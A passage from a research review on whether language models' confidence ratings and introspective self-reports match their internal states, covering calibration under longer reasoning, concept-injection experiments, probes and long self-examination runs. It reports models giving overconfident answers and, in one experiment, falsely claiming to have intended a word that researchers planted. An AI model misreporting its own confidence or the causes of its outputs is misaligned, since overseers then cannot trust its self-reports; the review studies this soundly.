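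Mei and colleagues also separately examined questions that a model got wrong at every level of effort. On these, calibration error rose by seven percentage points for o3-mini and two for Claude. But because accuracy on these questions is zero, calibration error equals the average stated confidence. Any general rise in confidence will therefore increase the error in this group, even if it improves calibration on questions the model gets right. The finding is still worrying for anyone who receives one of the wrong answers. Mei and colleagues point to a similar result in people, who tend to become more confident when they have longer to think, even if they don't change their answer.

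*Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025) describes a trace in which this happened. At high reasoning effort, GPT-OSS-20B began an answer with "maybe in 2005", went on to recall or invent details that fitted the date, and ended up "fairly sure" of it. Reasoning could not retrieve a date the model had never learned, but each new detail looked like more evidence, as the copied remarks about the painter did.

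Mei and colleagues tested whether a model can identify weak details in its own reasoning trace, as a careful reader might. In a new session, they gave the model the question, its earlier trace and its answer, and asked how likely the answer was to be right. In one case, o3-mini was asked what year the artist Jasper Johns commissioned a piece from Richard Serra. It guessed 1961, based on the artists' careers, with 75% confidence. The correct year was 1969. On the second pass, it criticized the trace for relying on guesses about dates and lowered its confidence to 20%.

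The second pass improved calibration for o3-mini and DeepSeek R1 but made it worse for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which became more confident after rereading its work. The share of Claude's ratings between 90% and 95% nearly doubled. A neutrally worded request for the second pass slightly increased the average calibration error, while asking the model to find flaws reduced it.

The second pass took place in a new session, so the model could use only the text and its general knowledge, like any other reader. The success with o3-mini and R1 therefore suggests that their traces contained signs of error that the first ratings had not taken into account. But there may be a simpler explanation. If a model is overconfident, any instruction that makes it more pessimistic will reduce its calibration error, even if it can't tell its good answers from its bad ones. The harshest version of the request slightly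 increased the error on StrategyQA, an easier set of questions, as one would expect if it lowered confidence on every question. Measuring the area under the ROC curve for each pass would help separate these explanations, because lowering every rating by the same amount leaves that area unchanged.

### How both results can be true

The studies disagree partly because they use different measures. Suppose a model gets half its answers right and says "80%" every time. Its calibration error is 0.30 and its ROC area is 0.5. After more reasoning, it says "95%" for every right answer and "85%" for every wrong one. Its ROC area is now a perfect 1, but its calibration error has risen to 0.45, because it is wrong every time it says "85%". Researchers would report that reasoning greatly improved the model if they measured ROC area, but that it made the model worse if they measured calibration error.

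The effect in Podolak and Verma's experiment was probably milder. The model got 63% of answers right, and its confidence averaged 95% in the right answers and 80% in the wrong ones, or about 89% overall. It had become much better at separating right from wrong answers but was still overconfident by about 26 points.

The experiments also cover different ranges of reasoning length. Podolak and Verma start from no reasoning, while Mei and colleagues start from low effort, at which a model already reasons. In the first few hundred tokens, a model may consider rival answers, and later it may mostly repeat or defend the answer it has settled on. How much extra reasoning can help also depends on the question. On GPQA, a model can work something out and find its own mistakes, whereas on SimpleQA it usually either knows the fact or doesn't.

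In *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration* (2025), Gemini 2.5 Flash had to judge how confident climate experts were in various statements. It went from 6% to 21.3% overconfident as its reasoning budget rose from 0 to 384 tokens. This apparent counterexample is little evidence of how well a model can report on itself, because a model that overestimates the experts' confidence has misjudged the experts.

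Later work has not removed the problem. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.94 between stated confidence and the actual chance of being right for five reasoning models, including o3 and Claude Sonnet 4, but only 0.48 for other models. The reasoning models may be more capable in other ways, so longer reasoning may not be the whole cause of the difference. In the same study, overconfidence increased as the questions got harder. *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026), which covers 15,282 traces from 15 models, found that training models to reason makes them acknowledge uncertainty more often, but that these acknowledgments often don't predict whether the answer is right. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (September 2026) still treated overconfidence as a problem, and reduced it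 by training models on confidence targets taken from their own repeated answers. The experiments that varied reasoning length used models from 2025, which are well behind the strongest ones now available, so the size of the effect could be quite different in newer models.

*Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* measures faithful calibration, which compares a model's expressed confidence with its internal confidence rather than with its accuracy. It estimates internal confidence from token probabilities, from activations and from the consistency of repeated answers. Reasoning did not automatically bring the model's stated confidence closer to its internal confidence, and prompts that helped ordinary models express confidence faithfully did not help reasoning models. The three estimates also conflicted for the same reasoning trace. A report of "60%" could therefore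 match the consistency of the model's repeated answers but not a probe's estimate from its activations, and the experimenter would have to decide which one the report was supposed to describe.

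## Experiments that plant a known state inside the model

An experimenter who plants a state in a model knows what that state is and doesn't have to choose between conflicting estimates of it. In concept injection, the experimenter adds a pattern for some word, such as "bread", to the model's activations while the model processes a prompt that never mentions bread. The prompt is the same with or without the pattern, so it can't explain a difference in the model's opening words.

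### How concept injection works

To make the pattern for "bread", Lindsey gave the model the request "Tell me about bread" and recorded its activations at one layer, on the last token before the reply. Lindsey then subtracted the average activations for the same request with 100 other words in place of "bread". This removed what the requests have in common and left a list of numbers more or less specific to bread, which researchers call a concept vector.

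To inject the concept, the software multiplies the vector v by a strength α and adds the result to the activations h at the same layer:

h′ = h + αv

Every later layer then works with the altered activations. Injection worked best at a layer about two-thirds of the way through the model, with a strength of 2 or 4. Models usually detected nothing at low strengths, while at high strengths the concept dominated the reply. For example, one model injected with "vegetables" wrote that "fruits and vegetables are good for me".

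Before the test, the model reads that a researcher can inject "thoughts" into its mind and will do so on half the trials. The researcher then asks whether the model detects an injected thought and, if so, what it is about. In Lindsey's main experiment, the injection started just before this question and continued through every token of the reply. The experiment used 50 different words, and another model, Claude Sonnet 4, graded the replies. A reply counted as a success if it was coherent, claimed to detect an injected thought, named the right concept, and made the claim before mentioning the concept.

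### Detecting before naming

Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, the most capable models that Lindsey tested, succeeded about 20% of the time at the best layer and injection strength. They never claimed an injection in 100 trials without one, so their successes didn't come from claiming an injection every time.

A successful reply might open with "I do detect an injected thought" and name the concept afterwards. This order is important because the model had written nothing about the concept when it reported the injection, so neither it nor an outside reader could have inferred the injection from its text. In one less impressive reply, after an injection of "amphitheaters" at a later layer, a model denied detecting anything, described its state as "my typical amphitheaters", wrote "wait, that's odd" and changed its answer. Writing more made this self-report more accurate, but an outside reader would have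 spotted the stray word too.

An injection might also push a model toward "yes" whatever the question. To check, Lindsey injected the same vectors while asking questions such as whether humans can breathe underwater without equipment, and found no increase in "yes" answers. Or injecting "bread" might make the model more likely to talk about bread, and claiming to detect an injection might be the easiest way to do that. So Lindsey tried a prompt that invited the model to talk about any concept if it detected nothing. Opus 4.1 still detected 18% of injections.

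The explanation in the prompt helped a lot. When Lindsey left it out and asked only whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, injecting a concept raised the rate of "yes" answers from 20% to 42%, but only two of the 50 replies suggested any awareness of that concept.

Lindsey could verify only two parts of a reply: the claim that a thought had been injected and the name of the concept. Models usually wrote much more. In one example, Opus 4.1 described the thought as "overly intense" and said it stood out unnaturally. Lindsey suspects that such details are embellishment, probably suggested by the wording of the prompt.

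In another experiment, Lindsey put an out-of-place word, such as "bread", into the model's reply and then asked the model about it. The model normally said the word was an accident. But when Lindsey had also injected the concept of bread into the activations before that word, the model tended to say it had intended the word. The text was the same in both cases, so the model's answer must have depended on stored activations. The claim of intent was still false, because Lindsey had chosen the word. A self-report can therefore draw on an earlier internal state and still be wrong about what caused the output.

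### Models that guess "apple"

Lindsey's success rate combines detecting an injection with naming it. Lederman and Mahowald measured the two separately in two large open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. They added 771 concepts to Lindsey's 50 and varied the layer and strength of the injection, for a total of more than 87,000 trials.

| | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Claimed an injection, at the best layer | 53.9% | 31.7% |
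| Named the right concept, at the best layer | 13.9% | 12.9% |
| Share of wrong names that were "apple" | 74.8% | 21.3% |
| Claimed an injection when there was none | 0 of 30 | 0 of 50 |

The first two rows exclude garbled and off-topic replies. Lindsey's 20% is more comparable to the second row than to the first, because Lindsey counted a reply as a success only if it included the right name. The grading for the second row was still lenient, since the grader accepted related words, such as "cold" for "snow".

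The models' wrong guesses were common, concrete and pleasant words, whatever the injected concept was. If the models could read the content of the injected pattern, their wrong guesses should at least have been close to the concept, such as "cake" for "bread". Qwen seems to treat "apple" as a default, giving it a probability of 97% when asked simply to name a word. Such a default can't be the whole explanation, because Llama gives "apple" only 0.01% for the same request, yet "apple" was its most frequent wrong guess too.

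Lederman and Mahowald conclude that detection is content-agnostic, meaning that a model detects that something has changed but not what. It then guesses at the content, much as Nisbett and Wilson thought people guess at the causes of their behavior.

Another experiment replaced the model's "Ok." at the start of the conversation with the name of the concept, such as "Bread." Without an injection, this out-of-place word never led either model to claim there was one. With an injection, the word helped the models name the concept more than it helped them detect the injection, at every layer. For Qwen, the largest gains were 17.7 percentage points in naming and 11.4 in detection. So a word in the text can help a model name a concept that it couldn't have named from its activations alone.

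### Why the right name comes later

Lederman and Mahowald also recorded where in Qwen's replies each guess appeared. Often the first word showed whether Qwen was claiming an injection. Wrong guesses came after about 12 words on average. Correct guesses came after about 15 words when the injection was at layer 20 and about 43 when it was at layer 35. Late guesses were therefore more likely to be right than early ones, which looks like a self-report that improves as the model writes.

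Qwen may have needed the extra words to examine its own state, or a longer reply may just have given the injection more chances to produce the concept's name. While the injection continues, it pushes each new token toward the concept. Suppose that each word has a 2% chance of naming the concept, regardless of the words before it. The chance that the name has appeared is then 22% after 12 words and 58% after 43, even if the model never examines its state. Once the name appears, the model can use it as evidence, as any other reader could.

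To test this, they stopped the injection at the end of the question, so that Qwen wrote its reply without further injection. The detection rate hardly changed, but for injections at layer 50 and above, the concept appeared in far fewer replies. At those layers, much of the apparent success in naming the concept must have come from the continued injection rather than from anything Qwen had identified before it began to answer.

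At layers 20 to 40, by contrast, stopping the injection made no significant difference to how often the concept appeared. Whatever the injection had left in the cache by the end of the question was apparently enough to produce the concept. These layers include all those at which Lederman and Mahowald timed the guesses, so continued injection probably doesn't explain why correct names came late there.

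So Qwen might have been gradually interpreting the stored pattern, or the pattern might have been biasing its choice of words, as a continuing injection would. Lederman and Mahowald lean toward the second explanation. They suggest that Qwen outputs "apple" by default unless the injected concept is strong enough to change that answer.

Another test would be to take the first forty words of a reply, before it names the planted concept, and have a copy of the model without that concept planted continue from them. If the copy named the concept as often as the original did, those words must have revealed it. If the copy named it less often, the original was using something that its text didn't contain, though this could still be a bias in its choice of words.

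### Other things a model will say yes to

A model's claim to detect an injection is weak evidence of introspection if the model would agree to anything while its activations are disturbed. Hahami, Sinha and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting the Disturbance*, found this problem in a small model, Llama 3.1 8B. Without an injection, the odds of "yes" against "no" on the detection question were about 1 to 52. A strong injection at the earliest layer raised them to about 1 to 2, but it raised the odds of "yes" by almost the same factor when the model was asked whether humans can breathe underwater. The two shifts were nearly identical across 40 combinations of layer and strength, so the answers to the detection question provided no evidence of introspection.

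Larger models mostly avoid wrongly answering "yes" to simple factual questions, but they do worse when the false claim resembles the true claim that a concept was injected. Lederman and Mahowald told Qwen that on half the trials a researcher would give it the sensation of having hands. At one setting, injecting an unrelated concept made it claim to feel hands 29% of the time. When they asked in the same format whether Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow's mind, it said yes in 16.3% of coherent replies. Both rates were lower than the detection rate at the same layers, so a bias toward "yes" could explain a fair number of Qwen's detections, but not all of them.

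They also showed Qwen a transcript of another model taking the test and asked whether that model had received an injected thought. At many layers, injecting a thought into Qwen made it say yes about the other model as often as about itself. At some early layers, it said yes much more often about itself. They first took this gap as a sign of direct access, but withdrew that argument when prompts of similar length about Qwen itself produced yes rates about as low as those for the other model.

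A gap often remained with a short prompt about another model, but the researchers were less confident in what it meant because they had by then seen how much depended on wording. This complicates comparisons between short and long self-reports, because a longer prompt alone can lower detection.

Singh and colleagues objected instead that in Lindsey's design, "someone altered my activations" and "my state is unusual" are true on exactly the same trials, so the model could answer correctly by detecting either one. They therefore added a "gaslight" condition, in which only the second was true. They left the model's activations alone but told it in the prompt that it was obsessed with some concept and that everything it wanted to say related to that concept.

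When the models could answer only "injection" or "nothing", Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B distinguished injected trials from normal ones, as Claude had. But they also often classified the gaslight trials as injections. This may be partly because neither answer quite fits a model that a strange prompt has pushed toward a concept. Singh and colleagues then added a third answer, that the text had manipulated the model. Llama performed near chance and favored "injection", while Qwen mostly answered "nothing". Gemma 3 27B largely passed the two-way test and failed the three-way one.

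These models couldn't tell a disturbance in their activations from an odd prompt. That doesn't mean they inferred their reports from the text, since injected and normal trials used the same wording. But they may have had access to very little, perhaps only that something was unusual. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that a system could monitor the content of its states without knowing where they came from, so failing to identify the source doesn't rule out introspection.

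A misleading prompt can also change how a model describes an altered state. In *Self-Reports Do Not Identify Self-Models*, Konrad altered the activations of three open models and asked them about emotion-like states. When the prompt included demonstrations that pointed to the wrong source, the models' reports moved toward the demonstrated answer.

### Finding where the injection was

Hahami and colleagues also asked the same small Llama model which of ten sentences they had injected a concept into, a question that a bias toward "yes" can't help it answer. They injected a concept into each sentence in turn so that any preference for a particular position would average out. The model had shown no real ability to detect injections in the yes-or-no test, but it picked the right sentence up to 88% of the time, against 10% by chance. When they injected a concept into two sentences at different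 strengths, it identified the stronger injection up to 83% of the time, against 50% by chance.

Both abilities disappeared when the injection was made after the early layers. Lindsey's injections worked best about two-thirds of the way through the model, so the two kinds of test may depend on different mechanisms.

In their nine-sentence test, Rubin and colleagues used the base version of OLMo 3 32B, which had not yet been trained to act as an assistant. Its accuracy was 89.6% for injections at the earliest layer but 37.7% at layer 6. Half of the injected vectors were random and represented no concept, and the model must have located at least 79% of these to reach 89.6% overall. The vectors were four times as long as the model's typical activations, and a model might locate such a large disturbance without identifying its content.

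In *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) made the task harder by adding the option that nothing had changed. They injected a concept at one of ten tokens, or at none, and labeled the positions in six ways.

| Model | Located the injection | Correctly answered "none" |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 54% | 89% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 44% | 63% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 66% | 88% |

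Random vectors of the same length didn't work here, so these models were not just responding to the size of the disturbance. The averages are somewhat inflated, because Zou and colleagues tested each model only on concepts it had done well on in earlier trials.

All these localization studies scored the first token of the answer, before the model had written anything it could use as evidence. They are strong evidence that the model has access to the planted state, but that state is quite unlike the ones people usually ask about. A model that can locate a large artificial disturbance may still be unable to report a slight preference for Ghent.

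### Signals that don't reach the answer

A model that denies an injection may still carry information about it. Researchers can look for this information with the logit lens, which converts an earlier layer's activations into token probabilities as if that layer were the last.

Pearson-Vogel and colleagues injected a concept into Qwen2.5-Coder-32B during the first exchange and stopped the injection before asking about it. When they asked without further explanation, the probability of "yes" was 0.3% with an injection and 0.2% without. Although the answers barely differed, the logit lens showed a clear difference between the two cases a few layers before the end, which shrank sharply in the last two or three layers. Lederman and Mahowald found a similar pattern in their two larger models. Even when these models answered "no", the ratio of "yes" to "no" in the middle layers was often 10 to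 1,000 times higher than on normal trials.

Changing the prompt can bring out some of this signal. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues added a document explaining how the cache could carry information about earlier states. The probability of "yes" rose to 39.9% with an injection, but only to 0.8% without one. The document also gave the model more text to read during the injection, but filler text of the same length made little difference, so the document's content must have mattered.

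That result depends on the question and the model. When Pearson-Vogel and colleagues asked more vaguely whether some concept seemed salient, the filler text produced the highest accuracy, 84%. For Llama 3.3 70B, the explanatory document reduced accuracy on the original question from 75% to 38%. The researchers say they don't fully understand why the wording matters so much.

Pearson-Vogel and colleagues also tested whether the model could identify the injected concept. They gave it a numbered list of nine concepts, reshuffled the list several times, and used the logit lens to read the model's choice. At best, the choices carried 1.66 of a possible 3.17 bits about the injected concept. The model nearly always identified "programming" but never "cats" or "bread". This seems to conflict with the view that detection is content-agnostic. Lederman and Mahowald reply that an injected concept can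 still affect the model without the model recognizing it as part of its own state. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues accept that their experiment can't rule this out.

### How an injection changes the answer

In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026), including Lindsey, traced the path from injection to answer in Gemma 3 27B. They broke the model's activity down into features, patterns that each tend to respond to something fairly specific. Some late-layer features, which they call gates, promote the answer "No" and are most active on trials without an injection. An injection activates many earlier-layer features, which they call evidence carriers, and these make the gates less active.

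To test this account, they returned the 200 leading gates to their normal levels during an injection, and detection fell from 39.5% to 10.1%. They also copied the turned-down levels into a run without an injection, and the model then claimed to detect one up to 25.1% of the time. The gates are therefore an important part of the mechanism but not all of it.

Different concepts activate different evidence carriers, which act on a shared set of gates. This could explain how a model detects many concepts without being able to name the one present. Naming a concept depends largely on separate mechanisms in later layers.

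The circuit is also evidence against a simple bias toward "yes". Macar and colleagues took pairs of concepts that Gemma detected well and injected the difference between their vectors in both directions. In 23.3% of pairs, both directions triggered detection, which couldn't happen if detection depended only on whether a vector pointed in a "yes" direction.

In their localization task, Zou and colleagues found a similar split among attention heads, the units that bring in information from earlier tokens. A group of 32 heads influenced whether the model reported any change, and one or two heads in a later layer helped select which position it reported. When they redirected those later heads to a different position, the model most often reported that position.

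Gemma's gates seem to develop mainly after the model has learned to predict text. The base version reported an injection about 40% of the time whether or not there was one. Macar and colleagues compared successive versions of OLMo 3.1 32B and found that reliable detection first appeared with preference training, in which the model learns to favor one answer over another. Training on example answers alone didn't produce it. Rubin and colleagues found that the base version of OLMo 3 could still locate injections very well, which is another sign that locating an injection and deciding whether there was one are different abilities.

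Some of this later training also hides the ability. When Macar and colleagues removed the activation pattern that leads Gemma to refuse requests, detection rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, and false claims on normal trials rose from zero to 7.3%. They also trained a single vector to encourage correct reports. Adding it to the model's activations raised detection by 75 percentage points on concepts not used in training, without any false claims. So the low success rates in standard tests come partly from a trained habit of answering "no".

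Sometimes a signal is easy to find in a model's activations but absent from its answer. Ferrara (2026), in *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, altered the activations of eight open models, with up to 15 billion parameters, while they worked on ordinary benchmark questions. The models' answers about whether anything had changed had an ROC area of 0.5007, almost exactly chance. In the two models Ferrara studied most closely, a probe on the same activations detected the change with 95.8% and 75% accuracy. The test was sensitive enough to detect accurate reports, since a model specially trained for this kind of report scored almost perfectly.

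Qwen2.5 7B, one of the eight models, always gave the same answer, but it was less confident in that answer after a real alteration. The answers alone would not have shown this difference, which had an ROC area of 0.647.

### Would a reasoning trace help?

Most of these experiments left no room for a reasoning trace. Lederman and Mahowald switched off Qwen's thinking mode with a command in the prompt. The localization studies read the answer from next-token probabilities, as did Pearson-Vogel and colleagues. Singh and colleagues used the first token the model wrote. In Lindsey's main experiment, the models could write freely, but a reply counted only if they reported an injection before mentioning the concept. These designs are good at excluding inference from text, but for the same reason they can't show whether writing at length would improve the report.

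Ferrara came a little closer to testing this by asking models about the alteration either before they had written anything or after they had answered the benchmark question. Their reports were no better than chance in either condition. But the extra text was about the benchmark question, not about the models themselves, and the models may have had no self-reporting ability for it to improve.

A researcher could test a long trace properly by stopping the injection before the trace begins and asking the model for a report at several points along it. At each point, an outside reader would try to guess the injected state from the same text the model had. If the model's reports improved but the reader's guesses did not, the model would probably be using something in the cache. The results might also differ in newer models. The two most capable models Lindsey tested did best, but among the rest,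 more capable models weren't reliably better.

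## Long self-examination and repeated ratings checked against activations

Two other studies looked at states that arise while a model writes or chats, without anyone planting them. Models wrote thousands of tokens about themselves in one study and answered with a single digit in the other.

### A thousand observations

In *When Models Examine Themselves*, Dadfar (2026) asked models to write 1,000 numbered observations of their own processing, called "pulls" in the prompt, in one reply. Dadfar gave them the question "what are you?" and told them to examine what happens when they process it, rather than answer it. Dadfar also asked them to invent vocabulary for whatever they found, "if anything", and to finish with one word that captured the process, or with no word.

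A run came to roughly 3,000 to 30,000 tokens, or 3 to 30 for each observation, including its number. Dadfar chose this length deliberately, arguing that developers train models to give certain answers to questions about themselves and that a model can't keep giving those answers for a thousand observations. Llama 3.1 70B, for example, started one run by describing a "brief pause in my processing", which it named "Cerebral Hiccup", and ended it with the word "silence". On this view, the later, sparser text is closer to what happens inside the model.

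Dadfar first collected 145 runs from Claude Opus 4.5, ChatGPT 5.2 and Grok 4.1 Thinking. All three model families produced words such as "shimmer", "loop" and "resonance". Dadfar also ran ten sessions with a prompt for 1,500 observations of a forest at dawn, and none of this vocabulary appeared. Outsiders can't read the activations of those models, so the rest of the study used open models, mainly Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen 2.5 32B.

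### Counting "loop"

For each token Llama wrote, Dadfar measured the overall size of the activations at one early layer as a single number. Lag-1 autocorrelation is the correlation between the size at one token and the size at the token before. It is near 1 when similar sizes follow each other, near 0 when the size at one token doesn't help predict the size at the next, and negative when large and small sizes alternate. Across 50 runs, the runs with more words like "loop", "recursive" and "circular" tended to have higher autocorrelation. The correlation between word count and autocorrelation was 0.44, so word count accounts for about a fifth of the variation in autocorrelation between runs.

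Dadfar concludes that the model writes "loop" when its activations follow repetitive patterns. But lag-1 autocorrelation is a poor measure of looping. It is 1 for the activation sizes 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, which never repeat, and −1 for 2, 8, 2, 8, 2, 8, which repeat perfectly. A high value mostly means that the size changes smoothly from one token to the next, which would be an odd thing to call a "loop".

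Dadfar tested whether the word alone explained the result by having the models write ordinary descriptions that used the same vocabulary, such as essays on roller coasters and knitting for "loop". The table compares the correlations. "Slow swings" means low-frequency spectral power, which measures how strongly the activation size rises and falls over long stretches of text.

| Model and word group | Activation measure | Self-examination (50 runs) | Descriptions (25 runs) |
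|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, "loop" | Autocorrelation | 0.44 | 0.05 |
| Llama, "surge" | Largest size | 0.44 | 0.60 |
| Qwen, "mirror" | Slow swings | 0.62 | −0.09 |
| Qwen, "expand" | Slow swings | 0.58 | −0.14 |
| Qwen, "resonance" | Largest size | 0.54 | 0.16 |

The "surge" row shows how a correlation can arise without self-examination. Essays about electrical surges produced larger peaks in Llama's activations than essays about crowds. The activations come from the same tokens as the words, so writing about something intense may be enough to produce both the word "surge" and a larger peak. Dadfar accepts this and doesn't count "surge" as introspection.

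The other four correlations are much weaker in the descriptions, which Dadfar takes as the main evidence that they are specific to self-examination. This evidence is weaker for "loop". By Dadfar's calculation, the control, with 25 essays, could reliably detect only correlations of 0.53 or more, so it could easily miss a true correlation of 0.44. A standard test of the difference between 0.44 and 0.05, with these numbers of runs, gives a p-value of about 0.10. The same test clearly favors a real difference for "mirror" and "expand", so the Qwen results are statistically stronger.

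Qwen's matches are harder to interpret as self-reports, though, because "mirror" isn't an obvious word for slow swings in activations. Qwen also wrote "loop", but that word is not among its reported matches. Dadfar chose the word groups before collecting any activations, paired them with measures by meaning, and corrected for nine tests. But the study also mentions several failed pairings outside those nine, and Dadfar did not preregister the list. If each model links words to activations in its own way, a reader can't learn anything about the activations from "mirror" until someone has worked out how that model uses the word.

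### Length, format and repetition

These correlations use the total number of times a word appears in a run. A longer run usually contains more of every word, and its activations may also differ for reasons unrelated to introspection. For instance, the text in these runs tends to shift from full sentences to terse fragments. If the typical activation size shifts too, that alone will raise the autocorrelation over the whole run.

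Dadfar did not correct the main counts for length, arguing that length is a result of introspection because a model that examines itself more deeply will write more. That could be true, but it assumes part of what the study is trying to show. A run might also be long because the model got stuck. Dadfar did correct for length in the essays about surges, and the correlation hardly changed (from 0.60 to 0.58). The length-corrected correlation for "loop" during self-examination would have been more useful.

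Another check used ten common words. "Pull" correlated with autocorrelation at 0.40, almost as strongly as "loop" did, while the other nine stayed below 0.32. Dadfar sets "pull" aside as a word from the instructions that tracks the output "by design". But "pull" has nothing to do with loops, and a model that labels every observation "Pull 1", "Pull 2" and so on will use it constantly. Its correlation therefore suggests that the format of a run, or the number of observations in it, affects autocorrelation, and either could explain some of the result for "loop".

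Dadfar's best argument against length as the explanation is that the essays were longer than the self-examinations and used loop words about nine times as often (39 per essay against 4.4 per run), yet showed no correlation. This doesn't quite rule out length, because length can only produce a correlation if it varies between runs. The self-examinations varied in length by up to a factor of ten, but the essays may all have been about equally long.

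For Qwen, Dadfar did more to control for length, dividing the measure of slow swings by the number of tokens. After this correction, the correlations were still 0.60 for "mirror" and 0.59 for "expand", while those for the common words were all below 0.13. The same correction reduced the correlation between "resonance" and faster swings from 0.45 to −0.04, so length entirely accounted for a result that would otherwise have looked as convincing as the others.

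Repetition is another possible explanation. *LoopGuard* (2026), a paper on breaking repetition loops, describes how a model that starts repeating itself can have trouble stopping, because the repeated text makes further repetition more likely. Runs averaged only 4.4 loop words, so one repeated sentence containing "recursive" could multiply the count. The activations would repeat too, which could raise or lower the autocorrelation depending on the sentence. In another part of the study, Dadfar excluded nine runs because counting words in repetitive text would be circular. In the main analysis, the correlation for "loop" fell to 0.38 without the outliers and to 0.36 when calculated from ranks, so a few extreme runs can't explain all of it.

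If a model gets stuck and then writes "loop", the word is accurate, but the model could have chosen it by reading what it had just written, as any reader could. So even if a correlation between such words and the model's activations remained after every correction for length, it would not show that the model has access to its internal states.

A better test, which Dadfar proposes, is to check within each run whether autocorrelation is higher in the passages where "loop" appears. The published correlations compare only whole runs, so they would be the same even if every "loop" came in a passage with unusually low autocorrelation, as long as the run's average was high. The proposed test would remove the effect of differences between runs in length and general style, but repetitive passages could still produce both the word and the higher autocorrelation.

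In March 2026, a month after the paper, *Replication Data* (2026) reported a failed attempt to reproduce the result, with data and code. The match between words and activations did not hold after correcting for length, nor did it hold in other models. Vocabulary did narrow and text did fall into repeating cycles, but this came from writing at length rather than from writing about oneself. Given the problems with "pull" and with the essays, this is probably the right explanation of the "loop" result. The failed replication also counts against the Qwen results, whose main support was that a second model showed the same kind of match.

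### Does long writing outlast training?

Even if the correlations were sound, they wouldn't show that self-reports get better with length, because Dadfar never varied the length. Every run used the same instruction to write 1,000 observations, and each activation measure covered the whole run. If a model relies less on trained answers as it writes more, its words should match its activations better in the last two hundred observations than in the first two hundred, but Dadfar didn't compare the two.

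It is also unclear what wearing off would mean, since the model produces its last observation with the same weights as its first, and training shaped all of them. Late in a run, the model is responding to a very strange input, hundreds of its own terse remarks. Its replies may well be less polished, but unpolished text can be just as uninformative about the process that produced it.

One result in the study suggests that long writing doesn't remove the prompt's influence. Some runs used a dismissive prompt that told the model "You are statistical pattern-matching with no interiority". In the Claude, ChatGPT and Grok runs, all 34 final words under the neutral prompt suggested experience, such as "wondering" and "presence". Under the dismissive prompt, 91% of 37 final words were mechanical, often "process". If writing a thousand observations removed outside influences and left only what the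 model found, the final words in the two groups should have been more similar.

In Llama, Dadfar compared the effect of the prompt with the effect of steering, which means adding a pattern to the activations while the model writes, as in concept injection. The pattern was the difference between the activations for the word "glint" when the model was reporting "glints" in its own processing and when it was describing light on a lake. This pattern also separated new prompts about the model's processing from prompts about other things. The only prompt that fell between the two groups was about the design of computer processors, so the pattern may have more to do with the topic of processing than with self-examination.

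Steering raised the number of introspective words per 1,000 characters from 13.8 to 16.6 under the neutral prompt and from 10.5 to 13.6 under the dismissive one. The average effect of steering was 0.59 standard deviations, compared with 1.17 for switching prompts. Dadfar infers that a "permission gate" controls how much introspective content the model expresses. But the prompt effect is twice as large in standard deviations mostly because steered runs vary more. In word counts, switching prompts made a difference of 3.3 per 1,000 characters, and steering made a difference of about 3. The dismissive prompt also tells the model that it has no inner life, so the model may use mechanical language simply because it is following that description, with no gate involved.

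Other prompts can push self-descriptions the opposite way. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026), a review, describes experiments in which instructions like "focus on focus itself" reliably led models to claim subjective experience. More introspective vocabulary, whether from steering or the prompt, is not evidence of more accurate reports, because word counts don't measure whether the reports are true.

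### A single digit

Martorell and Bianchi studied very short self-reports instead. They generated 100 ten-turn conversations for each of eight open models with 1 to 27 billion parameters, with Gemini 2.5 Flash playing the user. After each reply, they asked the model to rate how happy it was from 0 to 9 and to output only the number. They used the same method to ask how interested, focused and impulsive it was. They deleted each question and answer so that the ratings couldn't influence the rest of the conversation.

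Martorell and Bianchi also made a probe for each state. For happiness, they told the model to be happy or to be sad, had it answer neutral questions, and took the difference between the two sets of activations. To check the probes, they steered a model along each probe's pattern, and another model could usually tell which of two replies was meant to be happier (or more focused, and so on), with a median accuracy of 82%. They also told a model to express one state or its opposite, and the probe readings differed as expected in nearly every case. Still, a probe made this way may detect the mood a reply expresses, which they acknowledge may differ from a state of the model that is independent of the conversation.

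The ratings were only weakly related to the probe's reading over the model's last reply before the question. A reading one standard deviation higher was associated with a rating only 0.02 to 0.11 standard deviations higher, depending on the state. Even where the relationship was clearly positive, this reading explained an average of 2% of the variation in the ratings, compared with 13.6% for the reading at the start of the answer.

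The probe reading at the start of the rating differed from the reading at the start of an ordinary reply by a median of 3.1 standard deviations. This looks like reactivity in people who think aloud, with the question changing the state that the model then reports. But a question about the length of the previous reply moved the reading just as much, so being asked about feelings can't be the cause. A request for a single digit puts the model in an unusual situation, where a probe built on ordinary replies may not measure the same thing. The later reading also comes from the same pass that produces the rating, so the probe may partly be detecting the number the model is about to write.

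The model could in principle still use the earlier state, since the activations from its reply remain in the cache. Martorell and Bianchi looked for signs that it does and found no strong evidence.

Steering a model's activations along the relevant pattern changed its rating in the expected direction in 25 of 32 combinations of model and state, by an average of 0.9 to 2.1 points depending on the state. The conversation stayed the same, so the ratings depend on something in the activations, not only on the text. In the two smallest Llama models, though, half of the effects were no larger than the largest effect from steering along 20 random patterns.

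The ratings also weren't very specific. If a happiness rating measures happiness, it should follow the happiness probe more closely than the other three. Ratings followed their own probe most closely in only 9 of the 32 combinations, and chance would give 8, though a more sensitive comparison found somewhat more specificity than chance. The model's ratings of its own state rose and fell with its ratings of the user's state almost as much as with its ratings of "the assistant", so they may largely reflect the mood of the conversation. None of this improved reliably in the larger models, except that ratings of different states, and of the model and the user, became easier to tell apart.

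### What the chosen digit leaves out

All these results use an expected rating, which Martorell and Bianchi calculated by averaging the possible digits, weighted by their probabilities. The model never wrote this rating. Suppose a model gives 6 a probability of 30%, 7 a probability of 60% and 8 a probability of 10%. The expected rating is 0.3 × 6 + 0.6 × 7 + 0.1 × 8 = 6.8. If the probabilities later change to 15%, 55% and 30%, the expected rating rises to 7.15. If the software always picks the most likely token, the user sees "7" both times.

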